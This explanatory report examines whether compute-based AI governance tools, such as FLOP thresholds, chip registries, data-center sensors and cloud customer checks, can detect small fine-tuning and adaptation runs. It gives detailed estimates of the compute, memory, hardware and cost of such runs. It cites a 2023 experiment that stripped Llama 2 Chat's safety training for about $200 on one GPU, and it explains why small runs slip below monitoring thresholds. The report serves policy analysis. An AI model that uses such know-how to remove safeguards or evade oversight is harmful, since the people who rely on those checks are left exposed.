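# Can Compute Monitoring Detect Small Fine-Tuning and Adaptation Runs?

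## What does compute-based monitoring watch, and what is an adaptation run?

Compute monitoring is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it. "Compute" means computing power, which in practice comes from specialized chips, most of them Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) that companies install by the thousand in data centers. An official who knows where those chips are, who rents them and how heavily they are used knows a good deal about who could be building a powerful AI model. Governments have already based export rules and reporting requirements on this kind of information, and researchers have proposed more intrusive schemes for checking compliance with a future treaty.

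The designers of these tools had in mind enormous training runs that produce a new general-purpose model from scratch. Many people who train models instead download a finished one, or rent access to one, and train it a little further for their own purposes.

### How a base model becomes an adapted one

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. Pre-training sets these numbers. The developer feeds in text, split into word fragments called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. Software compares each prediction with the real token and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, a general system that others can build on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues,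 2024) notes that later "enhancements" typically need much less compute than pre-training.

Training produces a file of model parameters. Whoever has a copy benefits from all the computation used in training, and anyone can get a copy of an open-weight model because its developer publishes the parameters. An adaptation run is any further training of an existing model, and it takes several forms.

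Full fine-tuning repeats the loop of prediction and correction on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and can change all of the model's parameters.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers. For example, if a grid W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin grids, B (4,096 rows by 16 columns) and A (16 rows by 4,096 columns), and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as W. LoRA mostly saves memory, because the computer no longer stores corrections for every parameter. It reduces the arithmetic much less, because each token still has to pass through the whole model.

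In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, a model that imitates people's judgments, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. The chips spend much of their time generating the attempts, which is the same work they do when serving ordinary users.

Continued pretraining trains the model on more raw text, as in the original pretraining, but usually from one field or one language. It can use billions of tokens. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The two computations can happen in different places. For example, the teacher may generate its outputs on its owner's servers while the student trains on a machine in another country. The student's training looks like any other fine-tuning.

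An adaptation run can be large, since a company with ten thousand chips can spend months on reinforcement learning, but smaller runs are harder to monitor. Three examples are a desktop run, which fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card; a server run, which fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on one rented server with eight H100s (Nvidia data-center chips that are the field's standard unit of comparison); and a cluster run, which adapts a trillion-parameter model on 256 H100s. Even small runs can matter. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers with $200 and one GPU fine-tuned away the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. The altered model then complied with the vast majority of requests for harmful information.

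### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third takes two FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOPS, with a final S for "per second", measures speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international limits on training, uses FLOP for training runs and FLOPS for chips and clusters. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If it achieves 30 percent of that, as Sastry and colleagues assume, it performs about 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

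Total processing performance, or TPP, is the measure of chip speed in US export rules. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 990 times 16, or about 16,000. H100-equivalents express a mixed stock of hardware as a single figure, so 2,000 chips with half the speed of an H100 count as 1,000. The conversion ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for some jobs.

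A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which a duty applies. The best-known example is in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. At the rate above, ten thousand H100s would take about 39 days to reach that threshold. The cluster run would use less than a thousandth of that amount.

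### Why overseers chose compute

Tim Hwang was among the first to point out, in 2018, that control over computing power could shape what AI does to society. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned this idea into an engineering proposal for letting one government check that another has not secretly run a large forbidden training job. Under this proposal, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The chip's owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors later sample some of the chips and check that retraining from the record would reproduce the snapshots. Chip-producing countries track sales so that nobody can build up a stock of chips that inspectors never see.

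A year later, Sastry and colleagues made the general case for this kind of oversight, based on four properties that compute has and that data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack. Compute is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. It is excludable, because two people can't use the same chip at once, whereas anyone can use a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its production is concentrated in a few companies. ASML in the Netherlands was the only manufacturer of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan used them to make most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPU design. Sastry and colleagues also estimated that data-center AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced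 in 2022, which makes them manageable to track.

The argument works well for large clusters but weakens quickly as the number of chips falls. The eight-chip server that draws 10 kilowatts is no more conspicuous than a home charger for an electric car, and anybody can buy a gaming card. Both founding works acknowledge this. Shavit writes that his framework does not apply to small-scale training, though he accepts that fine-tuning an existing large model can cause substantial harm. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exclude small-scale compute from such rules to protect privacy and ordinary economic activity.

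The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also falls over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut it about threefold each year, so a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models at any given time will still need the largest clusters, and that their developers will stay few and visible. That argument holds for rules about frontier models but does little for rules about adaptation, where someone else has already done the large training run and published the resulting model.

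### Four channels

The oldest legal channel for compute monitoring is self-reporting above a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required US companies to notify the government of training runs above a set size and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the EU's threshold remains in force. Such rules target frontier developers and depend on them to count their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, the US and the UK and found that none had an independent technical means of checking the reported figures, or of detecting whether a developer had used fine-tuning or distillation to get around the thresholds. The thresholds in these jurisdictions also ignore inference, the running of a finished model (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*), so they do not count the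 work of the teacher model in distillation, which is all inference.

Chip tracking would use a registry to record who owns each advanced chip and location verification to confirm that the chip is still where its owner declared it. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version, in which inspectors count chips and install cameras, and a high-tech version, in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world and the delay in its replies gives a maximum distance from each server. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because several modest sites can now cooperate on one training run. Chip tracking is meant to find large stocks of chips that have left their declared site or were never declared, because a government could use them for a big covert run.

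Sensors in data centers help show what the chips are doing, which their location alone cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes how power meters and other analog sensors help inspectors estimate how much computing a site has done, so they can compare the total with the jobs the operator declared. Network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, allow a closer comparison. The inspectors hope to catch a large undeclared job inside a known facility. Baker and colleagues define "large" as thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

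Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers, modeled on those in banking, would require them to establish who their customers are and who owns them. Because most AI developers rent their chips, these checks could reveal who is buying compute on an industrial scale. The 2023 order planned such checks for foreign customers. A narrower US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips had been renting them in third countries, chiefly in Southeast Asia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The new rule requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That is the peak capacity of about 750 H100s, by a TechCrunch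 figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department also expects exporters to keep records of the data center's checks on who owns its customers.

### Three conditions for detection

Each of these channels can detect a run only if the run leaves a signal, someone can read that signal, and the signal distinguishes a prohibited run from a permitted one.

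Almost every run leaves some signal, since all computing uses electricity and all renting produces a bill, but the signal from a small run can be too small to detect. Suppose a data center holds 10,000 H100s and an inspector watches its total power draw. A run on eight of them uses 0.08 percent of the chips, and ordinary fluctuations in everyone else's work would hide it. Baker and colleagues left small-scale use out of their study partly for this reason, since verification based on random samples and approximations may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

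A monitor needs both access and a reason to look. The desktop run draws a few hundred watts and warms a room, but the only instrument nearby is a household electricity meter. This gap is partly deliberate. Shavit calls the alternative, policing people's personal computers, "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds." A cloud provider is much better placed to observe the server run, but it sees only its own machines, so a customer who splits work among several providers leaves each one with a fragment.

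Separation is the hardest to achieve. Shavit wrote in 2023 that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He compared the problem with uranium, which the same centrifuges can enrich for a power station or for a bomb. The comparison works for large training runs because the forbidden product differs in degree, which an inspector can measure. If a treaty caps training compute, exceeding the cap is itself the violation. For adaptation runs, total compute is almost no help in distinguishing harmful runs from benign ones. A hospital that tunes a model on its discharge notes and a criminal who removes the same model's refusals may use the same card for the same number of hours.

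Inspectors could tell the two apart if they saw the data, and some designs would let them learn something about it. For example, they could use Shavit's training records to confirm whether a dataset contains code for cyberattacks. Baker and colleagues think that security features on the chips, or network taps, might extend oversight even to small deployments of frontier models, but they expect evaders to get around these measures until research on them has advanced substantially. Such checks also need hardware that can carry them out and an owner who agrees to them, and someone running a downloaded model on a gaming card has not agreed to any.

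## How much compute does an adaptation run use?

Two numbers largely determine the compute in a training run: how many parameters the model has, and how many tokens pass through it. Engineers usually estimate the total with a short formula:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

The token count includes repeats. A run that goes over a one-million-token dataset three times, or for three "epochs", trains on three million tokens.

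The 6 is the number of operations the chip does per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running sum. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts this as two operations. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers to calculate how to correct the parameters. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for satellite data, divides this pass into two steps that take the same amount of compute. In one, the chip calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, a result that the preceding layer needs for its own correction. In the other, it calculates how the error depends on each of the layer's parameters. Each step takes two more operations per parameter, so the total is six.

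The formula leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the operation that compares each token with the others in its sequence, and this part grows with sequence length. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) puts it, as a fraction of the formula's total, at the sequence length divided by six times the model's width. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. At a width of 4,096, common in 8-billion-parameter models, the omitted part adds about 8 percent at 2,048 tokens and a third at 8,192. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared the formula with a fuller count for models of various sizes and found the differences too small to affect its analysis.

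Saving memory by recomputing intermediate results matters more, because it raises the 6 to an 8. A chip needs the intermediate results of the forward pass to compute the corrections. When these take up too much memory, the software can discard them and calculate them again later, which amounts to a second forward pass. Small teams are probably the most likely to do this, since they have the least memory to spare.

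For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses only the parameters that are active for each token. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them, so the rest do no arithmetic for that token. The cluster run adapts a model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 20 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP. An official who used the full trillion would get 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, twenty times too much, and would place the run above a threshold that it doesn't reach.

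### Why LoRA saves memory but only a third of the arithmetic

The 4,096-by-4,096 grid W described earlier shows where LoRA's savings come from. For each token, full fine-tuning does about 16.8 million multiply-and-add steps in the forward pass, the same number to carry the error back through W, and the same again to compute a correction for every number in W, for a total of about 50.3 million.

LoRA still needs the forward pass, and it must carry the error back because the layers before W need it for their own training. It skips only the corrections to W. The two thin grids that LoRA trains add about 0.4 million steps, for a total of 33.9 million, or 67 percent of the figure for full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by Thinking Machines, an AI company that promotes fine-tuning, derives the same ratio, slightly more than two-thirds, for any case where the added grids are thin.

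The memory savings are much larger. For each parameter it changes, training software usually stores a correction and two running averages of past corrections, often at 32 bits each, while the parameter itself takes only 16 bits. For W, the parameters occupy about 34 megabytes and these extra numbers about 200. With LoRA, they are stored only for the 131,072 new parameters and take less than 2 megabytes. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, whereas LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. LoRA therefore lets many more machines do a job but shortens the job only modestly.

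Recalculating intermediate results to save memory adds roughly as many FLOPs as LoRA removes. A LoRA run that does this makes two forward passes and one backward step, which is 2 + 2 + 2 again, so 6 is a fair estimate for small runs as well as for full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction and reasoning datasets with adapters of many sizes. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, so its compute saving did not reduce how much the model learned, but it fell behind once the dataset exceeded what the adapter could store. That limit can be estimated from the study's approximations that text carries roughly one bit of new information per token and that a network can store about two bits per parameter. The 10 million tokens of the desktop run then contain at most 10 million bits. An adapter of the size described above, on an 8-billion-parameter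 model, has about 48 million parameters and could hold about 96 million bits. The margin is wide, though its size is uncertain because the two-bit figure comes from artificial datasets and very long training.

### The three runs in hours, dollars and kilowatt-hours

A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. An H100 running at 30 percent of its peak speed performs 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP in that time. The server run needs 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 39 GPU-hours, which eight chips finish in about five hours. The cluster run needs about 5,600 GPU-hours, or 22 hours on 256 chips.

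The desktop estimate assumes an RTX 4090, a gaming card Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its peak speed at 16-bit precision is about 330 trillion operations per second, a third of an H100's. At 30 percent of that speed, the run's 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP would take an hour and twenty minutes. A published measurement suggests this is about right. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 20-billion-parameter model processed 10,944 prompt tokens per second on the newer RTX 5090. That model has about 3.6 billion active parameters, so the card was doing roughly 79 trillion operations per second. At that speed the desktop run would take 1.7 hours. Training is more demanding than processing a prompt, though, so a home user may need an evening.

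GPU rental prices vary widely. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists an H100 at $4.50 an hour on demand. Spot machines, which the company can take back when other customers want them, start at $0.79. The on-demand price was $3.85 until October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. SMM's Chinese market report *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* quotes 1.92 yuan (less than 30 US cents) an hour for an RTX 4090, a consumer card.

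The electricity figures assume 600 watts for the whole desktop computer and 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, excluding cooling. The last three lines of the table compare each run with three thresholds: 10^23 FLOP, roughly where EU guidance begins to treat a model as general-purpose; 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk; and 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order.

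| | Desktop run | Server run | Cluster run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 8 billion | 70 billion | 50 billion (of 1 trillion) |
| Training tokens | 10 million | 100 million | 20 billion |
| Total FLOP | 4.8 × 10^17 | 4.2 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Hardware | 1 RTX 4090 | 8 H100s | 256 H100s |
| GPU-hours | 1.3 | 39 | 5,600 |
| Duration | 1.3 hours | 5 hours | 22 hours |
| Rental cost | $0.40 | $180 | $25,000 |
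| Electricity | 0.8 kWh | 50 kWh | 7,000 kWh |
| Times smaller than 10^23 | 210,000 | 2,400 | 17 |
| Times smaller than 10^25 | 21 million | 240,000 | 1,700 |
| Times smaller than 10^26 | 210 million | 2.4 million | 17,000 |

The server run uses less electricity than a full charge of a typical electric car. The cluster run uses about as much as an average American household does in eight months, but it draws 320 kilowatts and finishes in under a day. Spot prices would cut the rental bill to about $31 for the server run and about $4,400 for the cluster run, if the machines stayed available throughout.

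The 30 percent is the least certain number here. An inefficient setup might reach only 15 percent, and the server run would then take ten hours and cost $350. A very good one might reach 50 percent. Neither would change the comparison with the thresholds, which depends on the total number of operations and not on how fast a chip performs them.

### Published runs

The adaptation projects that researchers describe in detail tend to be larger than the server run and smaller than the cluster run. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a military example. A team from Korean universities and the defense company Hanwha Systems adapted Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba, to American military doctrine. Hanwha provided nearly all the funding. The team collected 8,119 public documents, totaling 126 million tokens, from the websites of the US armed services and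 the Pentagon, and kept 107 million tokens after removing duplicates and poor-quality text.

Training had four stages and used two or three B200s, the Nvidia generation after the H100. The first stage, continued pretraining, made one pass through the doctrine and 10 million tokens of ordinary web text, which was included to keep the model from forgetting general knowledge. The team reports about 4 GPU-hours for this stage, 80 and 22 for two rounds of fine-tuning on 255,000 questions and answers about defense mixed with general instructions, and 60 for a last stage in which the model learned to prefer the better of two answers. The total of 166 GPU-hours would cost about $1,400 at Nebius's on-demand price of $8.50 per GPU-hour.

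A B200 has a peak speed of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 166 GPU-hours could have produced at most 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The real figure is probably between 2 × 10^20 and 5 × 10^20, roughly five to twelve times the server run. The first stage provides a check on the 30 percent assumption. The formula gives 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP for its 117 million tokens, and the chips needed about four GPU-hours, so they averaged about 16 percent of peak speed. The reported times are round numbers and the team may have used the recalculation trick, but small teams evidently can't count on reaching 30 percent.

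This small amount of compute raised the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about doctrine and defense news from 72 to 86 percent. Qwen3-30B, a larger model without the extra training, scored 78 percent, and GPT-5 scored 92. Nearly half of the gain came from the first stage, for which four GPU-hours would cost about $34. The evidence is weaker because the same team built the test from the same collection of documents, although they kept the source passages out of the training data and five practitioners from a defense company checked a sample of 400 questions. The test also measures whether a model knows what the manuals contain, which doesn't show that it would be useful to an army in the field.

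EdgeRunner AI, an American company, builds models for soldiers to run on laptops and other local machines. FitzGerald and colleagues at the company fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b for ten epochs on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. The company reports that the fine-tuned model matched or beat GPT-5 in most settings on four military test sets, which it wrote itself and keeps private for national security reasons. The training software packed the records into sequences of 4,096 tokens. Even if every record had filled a whole sequence, ten epochs would come to 66 billion tokens and about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Questions with short answers are much shorter than that, so the true total is probably several times smaller.

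Other teams have done similar work with less compute. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025) describes how a French team adapted the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B-Instruct to the defense domain for a 2025 competition, once with only the organizers' data and once with additional data. Their models improved on defense knowledge and tasks without losing general ability. All three projects started from models that anyone could download, with at most about 20 billion parameters.

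### Where adaptation stops being small

Reinforcement learning can use far more compute than these projects did. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model is corrected on every token of an example answer, but in the common form of reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score for all of them. Thinking Machines estimates that this provides about one bit of information per attempt, roughly a thousand times less per token than fine-tuning on examples. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of at most 320,000 bits. Even a LoRA adapter of the lowest possible rank, with 3 million parameters, has more than enough capacity for that, and in the experiments it did as well as full fine-tuning. Such a run takes a great deal of compute, but its result may fit in a file of a few megabytes.

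The formula also applies to reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts 6 FLOP per parameter per token for each update. Generating the attempts adds another forward pass, bringing the total to about 8. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or 5.3 million attempts in total. Its base model has 37 billion active parameters. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per attempt, the run took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1.6 × 10^22 if the average was 10,000. That would make it one to three times the size of the cluster run. The difference in GPU-hours would be larger, because a chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for memory and falls well short of 30 percent utilization.

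DeepSeek's run was an early one, and later reinforcement learning runs could use more compute. The model produces its own training text, so a laboratory can continue for as long as it has chips and problems that software can grade. Running 10,000 H100s for three months at 30 percent of peak would perform 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Such a run would need a data center that draws more than 12 megawatts, which monitors have a good chance of noticing.

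Continued pretraining can also use a lot of compute, though the supply of text limits it in most specialized fields. A developer would need about 330 billion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP with the cluster run's model. Park and colleagues found 126 million tokens in the public doctrine of the whole US military, about 1/2,600 of that amount. A company can find enough text to reach 10^23 FLOP in a major language or in programming, but it would run out long before then with field manuals or tax law, and repeating the same documents helps only up to a point.

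There is no sharp boundary between small and large adaptation runs, but 10^23 FLOP is a reasonable upper limit for a small one. A run of that size would take 256 H100s about 15 days and cost about $420,000 at the on-demand price. The operator would need a budget, a cloud contract or its own cluster, and probably several engineers. Every run in the table is below this limit, and the server and desktop runs are so far below it that no plausible error in the estimate would put them above it.

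### Failed attempts and repeated runs

Developers seldom get the result they want the first time, so a project uses more compute than its final run. FitzGerald and colleagues did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs to produce one model, most of them lasting a single epoch to save compute. Even if every run but the last had been that short, the project would have used about 50 epochs of training, five times the ten that produced the final model.

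Some of these experiments failed. In one, the team raised the learning rate, which sets how much each correction changes the model, to ten times its final value and used smaller batches. The resulting model's error rate on infantry questions was about six times that of the final one. In another series, they also trained on reasoning that a larger model had written for the whole dataset, and the results got worse every time. Park and colleagues also trained versions with some stages left out to see what each stage contributed, and the 166 GPU-hours exclude these runs.

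Repeated attempts matter most for projects that are already fairly big. Forty attempts at the server run use 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP in total and cost about $7,000, which is still only about one-sixtieth of 10^23 FLOP, but seventeen attempts at the cluster run reach 10^23. Whether this puts the project over a legal threshold depends on whether the law adds the attempts together. A monitor who sees only separate one-day jobs, perhaps at different providers, may not know that they belong to the same project.

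Finding good settings also takes much less compute once others have published theirs. FitzGerald and colleagues published the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs that worked for them, and Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning across 14 models. A team that adapts one of the same models on similar data can start from these values and may need only a few runs to get a usable result.

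## What hardware does it take to adapt a large open-weight model?

Memory capacity, more than speed, determines which machines can adapt a given model. A chip with half the speed takes twice as long, which a patient owner may accept. A chip without enough memory for the model can't do the job unless its owner stores the excess elsewhere, where access is slower. GPU memory transfers data to the processor at between one and several trillion bytes a second, compared with a few hundred billion for ordinary computer memory and around ten billion for a solid-state drive.

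### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Engineers usually estimate the memory needed for full fine-tuning with a count from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models. The count is for runs that use Adam, the standard optimizer (the part of the software that turns corrections into parameter changes).

A parameter stored at 16 bits takes 2 bytes, and its correction, called a gradient, takes another 2. Adam keeps two running averages at 32 bits, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, which take 4 bytes each. The software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameter, for 4 more bytes, because a single change is often too small to register at 16 bits. For a parameter near 0.05, neighboring values in the most common 16-bit format are about 0.00024 apart, and one step of fine-tuning may move it by only 0.00001. The total is 2 + 2 + 8 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics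 for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this figure.

The chip also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the amount depends on how many tokens it processes at once. A 70-billion-parameter model typically has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. With the recomputation trick, the chip saves one list of 16-bit numbers per layer, which takes 1.3 megabytes per token, or about 5 GB for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Saving every intermediate result would take more than ten times as much. Users who run short of memory can process fewer tokens at a time, but they can't reduce the 16 bytes so easily.

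The table applies the count to four model sizes. The two largest correspond to Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which have about 1 trillion and 2.8 trillion parameters according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). An H100 has 80 GB of memory. The figures exclude activations.

| Parameters | Full fine-tuning | H100s to hold that | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
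|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 2 | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 1.1 TB | 14 | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | 200 | 2 TB | 500 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 45 TB | 560 | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

Mixture-of-experts models need far more memory than their compute would suggest, because the hardware has to store every expert even though each token uses only some of them. The cluster run therefore has to store all one trillion of its model's parameters. Its 256 H100s have 20 TB of memory in total, enough for full fine-tuning. The server run's eight H100s have 640 GB, a little over half of what full fine-tuning of its 70-billion-parameter model would need, so it has to use LoRA or one of the methods below.

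### Fitting a 70-billion-parameter model on one card

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits a parameter can take only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If the parameters in a group lie between −0.08 and 0.07, 16 values spaced 0.01 apart cover the range, and 0.043 becomes 0.04. A training step that moves a parameter by 0.00001 would be rounded away. People therefore freeze the 4-bit parameters and train LoRA's small grids beside them at higher precision.

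The frozen weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 35 GB at 4 bits each. A rank-16 LoRA add-on has about 200 million parameters, which take about 3 GB at 16 bytes each. With 5 GB of activations, the total is about 44 GB. That fits easily on one H100 and barely fits on a 48 GB card, but is too much for a 24 GB gaming card. Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced this combination of 4-bit weights and LoRA in 2023 under the name QLoRA. They used it to train a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB card and reported the same quality as 16-bit fine-tuning.

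The rounding introduces errors, and the chip spends extra time converting the weights back to 16 bits whenever it uses them. LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang software for running models, measured the errors during a recent reinforcement learning run on Kimi K3, in which a 4-bit copy of the model wrote the answers and a 16-bit copy learned from them. The probabilities that the two copies gave to the same tokens differed on average by about 0.002 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly a fifth of a percent, and the gap did not grow over twelve hours. K3 is a favorable case because Moonshot itself distributes the model in a 4-bit format. A model that someone else compresses after its release may lose more accuracy.

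A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits needs at least 500 GB, and usually more, because the quantization scales take up space and developers often leave sensitive parts at higher precision. The 4-bit Kimi K3 download in SparkLab's *Kimi K3 NVFP4* is 1.61 TB, 15 percent more than the table's figure. LoRA can also need a lot of memory on a model of this kind. If every expert got its own rank-16 add-on, with experts of the size used in DeepSeek-V3, the add-ons would have about 10 billion parameters and need 160 GB. Thinking Machines avoided this in its tests by dividing the rank by the number of active experts. Many such models have eight active experts, so this would reduce the 160 GB to 20 GB. One server with eight H100s might then just hold a trillion-parameter model for LoRA training. Eight B200s, with about 1.5 TB, would hold it comfortably.

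### Splitting a model or moving part of it off the GPU

Teams with several cards can divide the 16 bytes per parameter among them. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) describes three stages of division, which the *ZeRO* paper introduced. Stage 1 divides only the optimizer's data, including the 32-bit copy of the parameters, so each of N cards holds 4 + 12/N bytes per parameter. Stage 2 also divides the gradients, so each card holds 2 + 14/N. Stage 3 divides everything, so each card holds 16/N. For a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 H100s, stage 2 needs 201 GB per card and stage 3 needs 70 GB, so only stage 3 fits.

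The drawback is the time spent on communication. At stage 3, each card holds only a sixteenth of the weights and has to fetch the rest from the other cards, layer by layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Over a 400-gigabit network link, the fetching takes nearly 3 seconds per pass. The arithmetic for one sequence of 4,096 tokens takes about 6 seconds, so a badly arranged run could spend as much time waiting as computing. Links between cards in the same server are many times faster.

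Offloading moves part of the 16 bytes into the computer's ordinary memory. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes a method in which the GPU keeps the 16-bit weights and does the forward and backward passes. The GPU sends the gradients to ordinary memory, where the main processor (CPU) updates the 32-bit copy and sends new weights back. For the server run's model, this leaves 140 GB on the eight H100s and puts 980 GB in ordinary memory, which a rented server of this class can usually hold.

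The delay is modest if each update covers many tokens. For example, the eight chips take about 46 seconds to process an update of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Moving the gradients out and the weights back adds about a second, and the CPU takes several more seconds to work through about a terabyte of optimizer data. So the server could fine-tune all 70 billion parameters, and the run would take perhaps 10 to 20 percent longer.

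Solid-state drives are cheaper still, and *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes ZeRO-Infinity as a system that uses them for this purpose. But the drives are much too slow for the largest models. Fully fine-tuning a trillion parameters means reading and rewriting 12 TB of optimizer data at every update. Fast drives with a combined speed of 50 GB a second would take eight minutes per update, so a thousand updates would take more than five days for disk traffic alone.

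### Recent tests on very large models

KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes LoRA training on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on a machine with two RTX 4090 gaming cards. The experts stayed in ordinary memory, where the CPU did their arithmetic, while the graphics cards handled attention, which has few parameters. Training took about 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of ordinary memory. The cards had 48 GB each, twice what Nvidia puts on an RTX 4090, so someone had modified them. Three or four unmodified cards would have about the same total GPU memory.

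The setup trained on 40 tokens a second. At that speed, the desktop run's 10 million tokens would take 2.9 days, the server run's 100 million would take a month, and the cluster run's 20 billion would take almost sixteen years. The setup is suited to giving a very large model a small amount of training, and the developers used it that way, with datasets of at most 20,000 examples. On multiple-choice questions from a dataset of African medical exams, the model's accuracy rose from 58 to 79 percent. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that they trained in the same way reached 48 percent, which is a good reason to use the larger one. They present their results as evidence that the method can work and don't claim that it works in general.

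The software has improved since. noze's *KTransformers* describes claimed support for newer open models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2, in a June 2026 version. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading*, ran models of 284 to 753 billion parameters with some of the experts in ordinary memory, on hardware ranging from Nvidia's small L4 card to the B200. They got 1.9 to 15.5 times the throughput of the best earlier systems. They measured only the speed of running models, not training them, but reinforcement learning spends much of its time running the model. SparkLab runs Kimi K3 on a desktop computer by reading experts from a solid-state drive as each token needs them, but it hasn't trained K3 that way.

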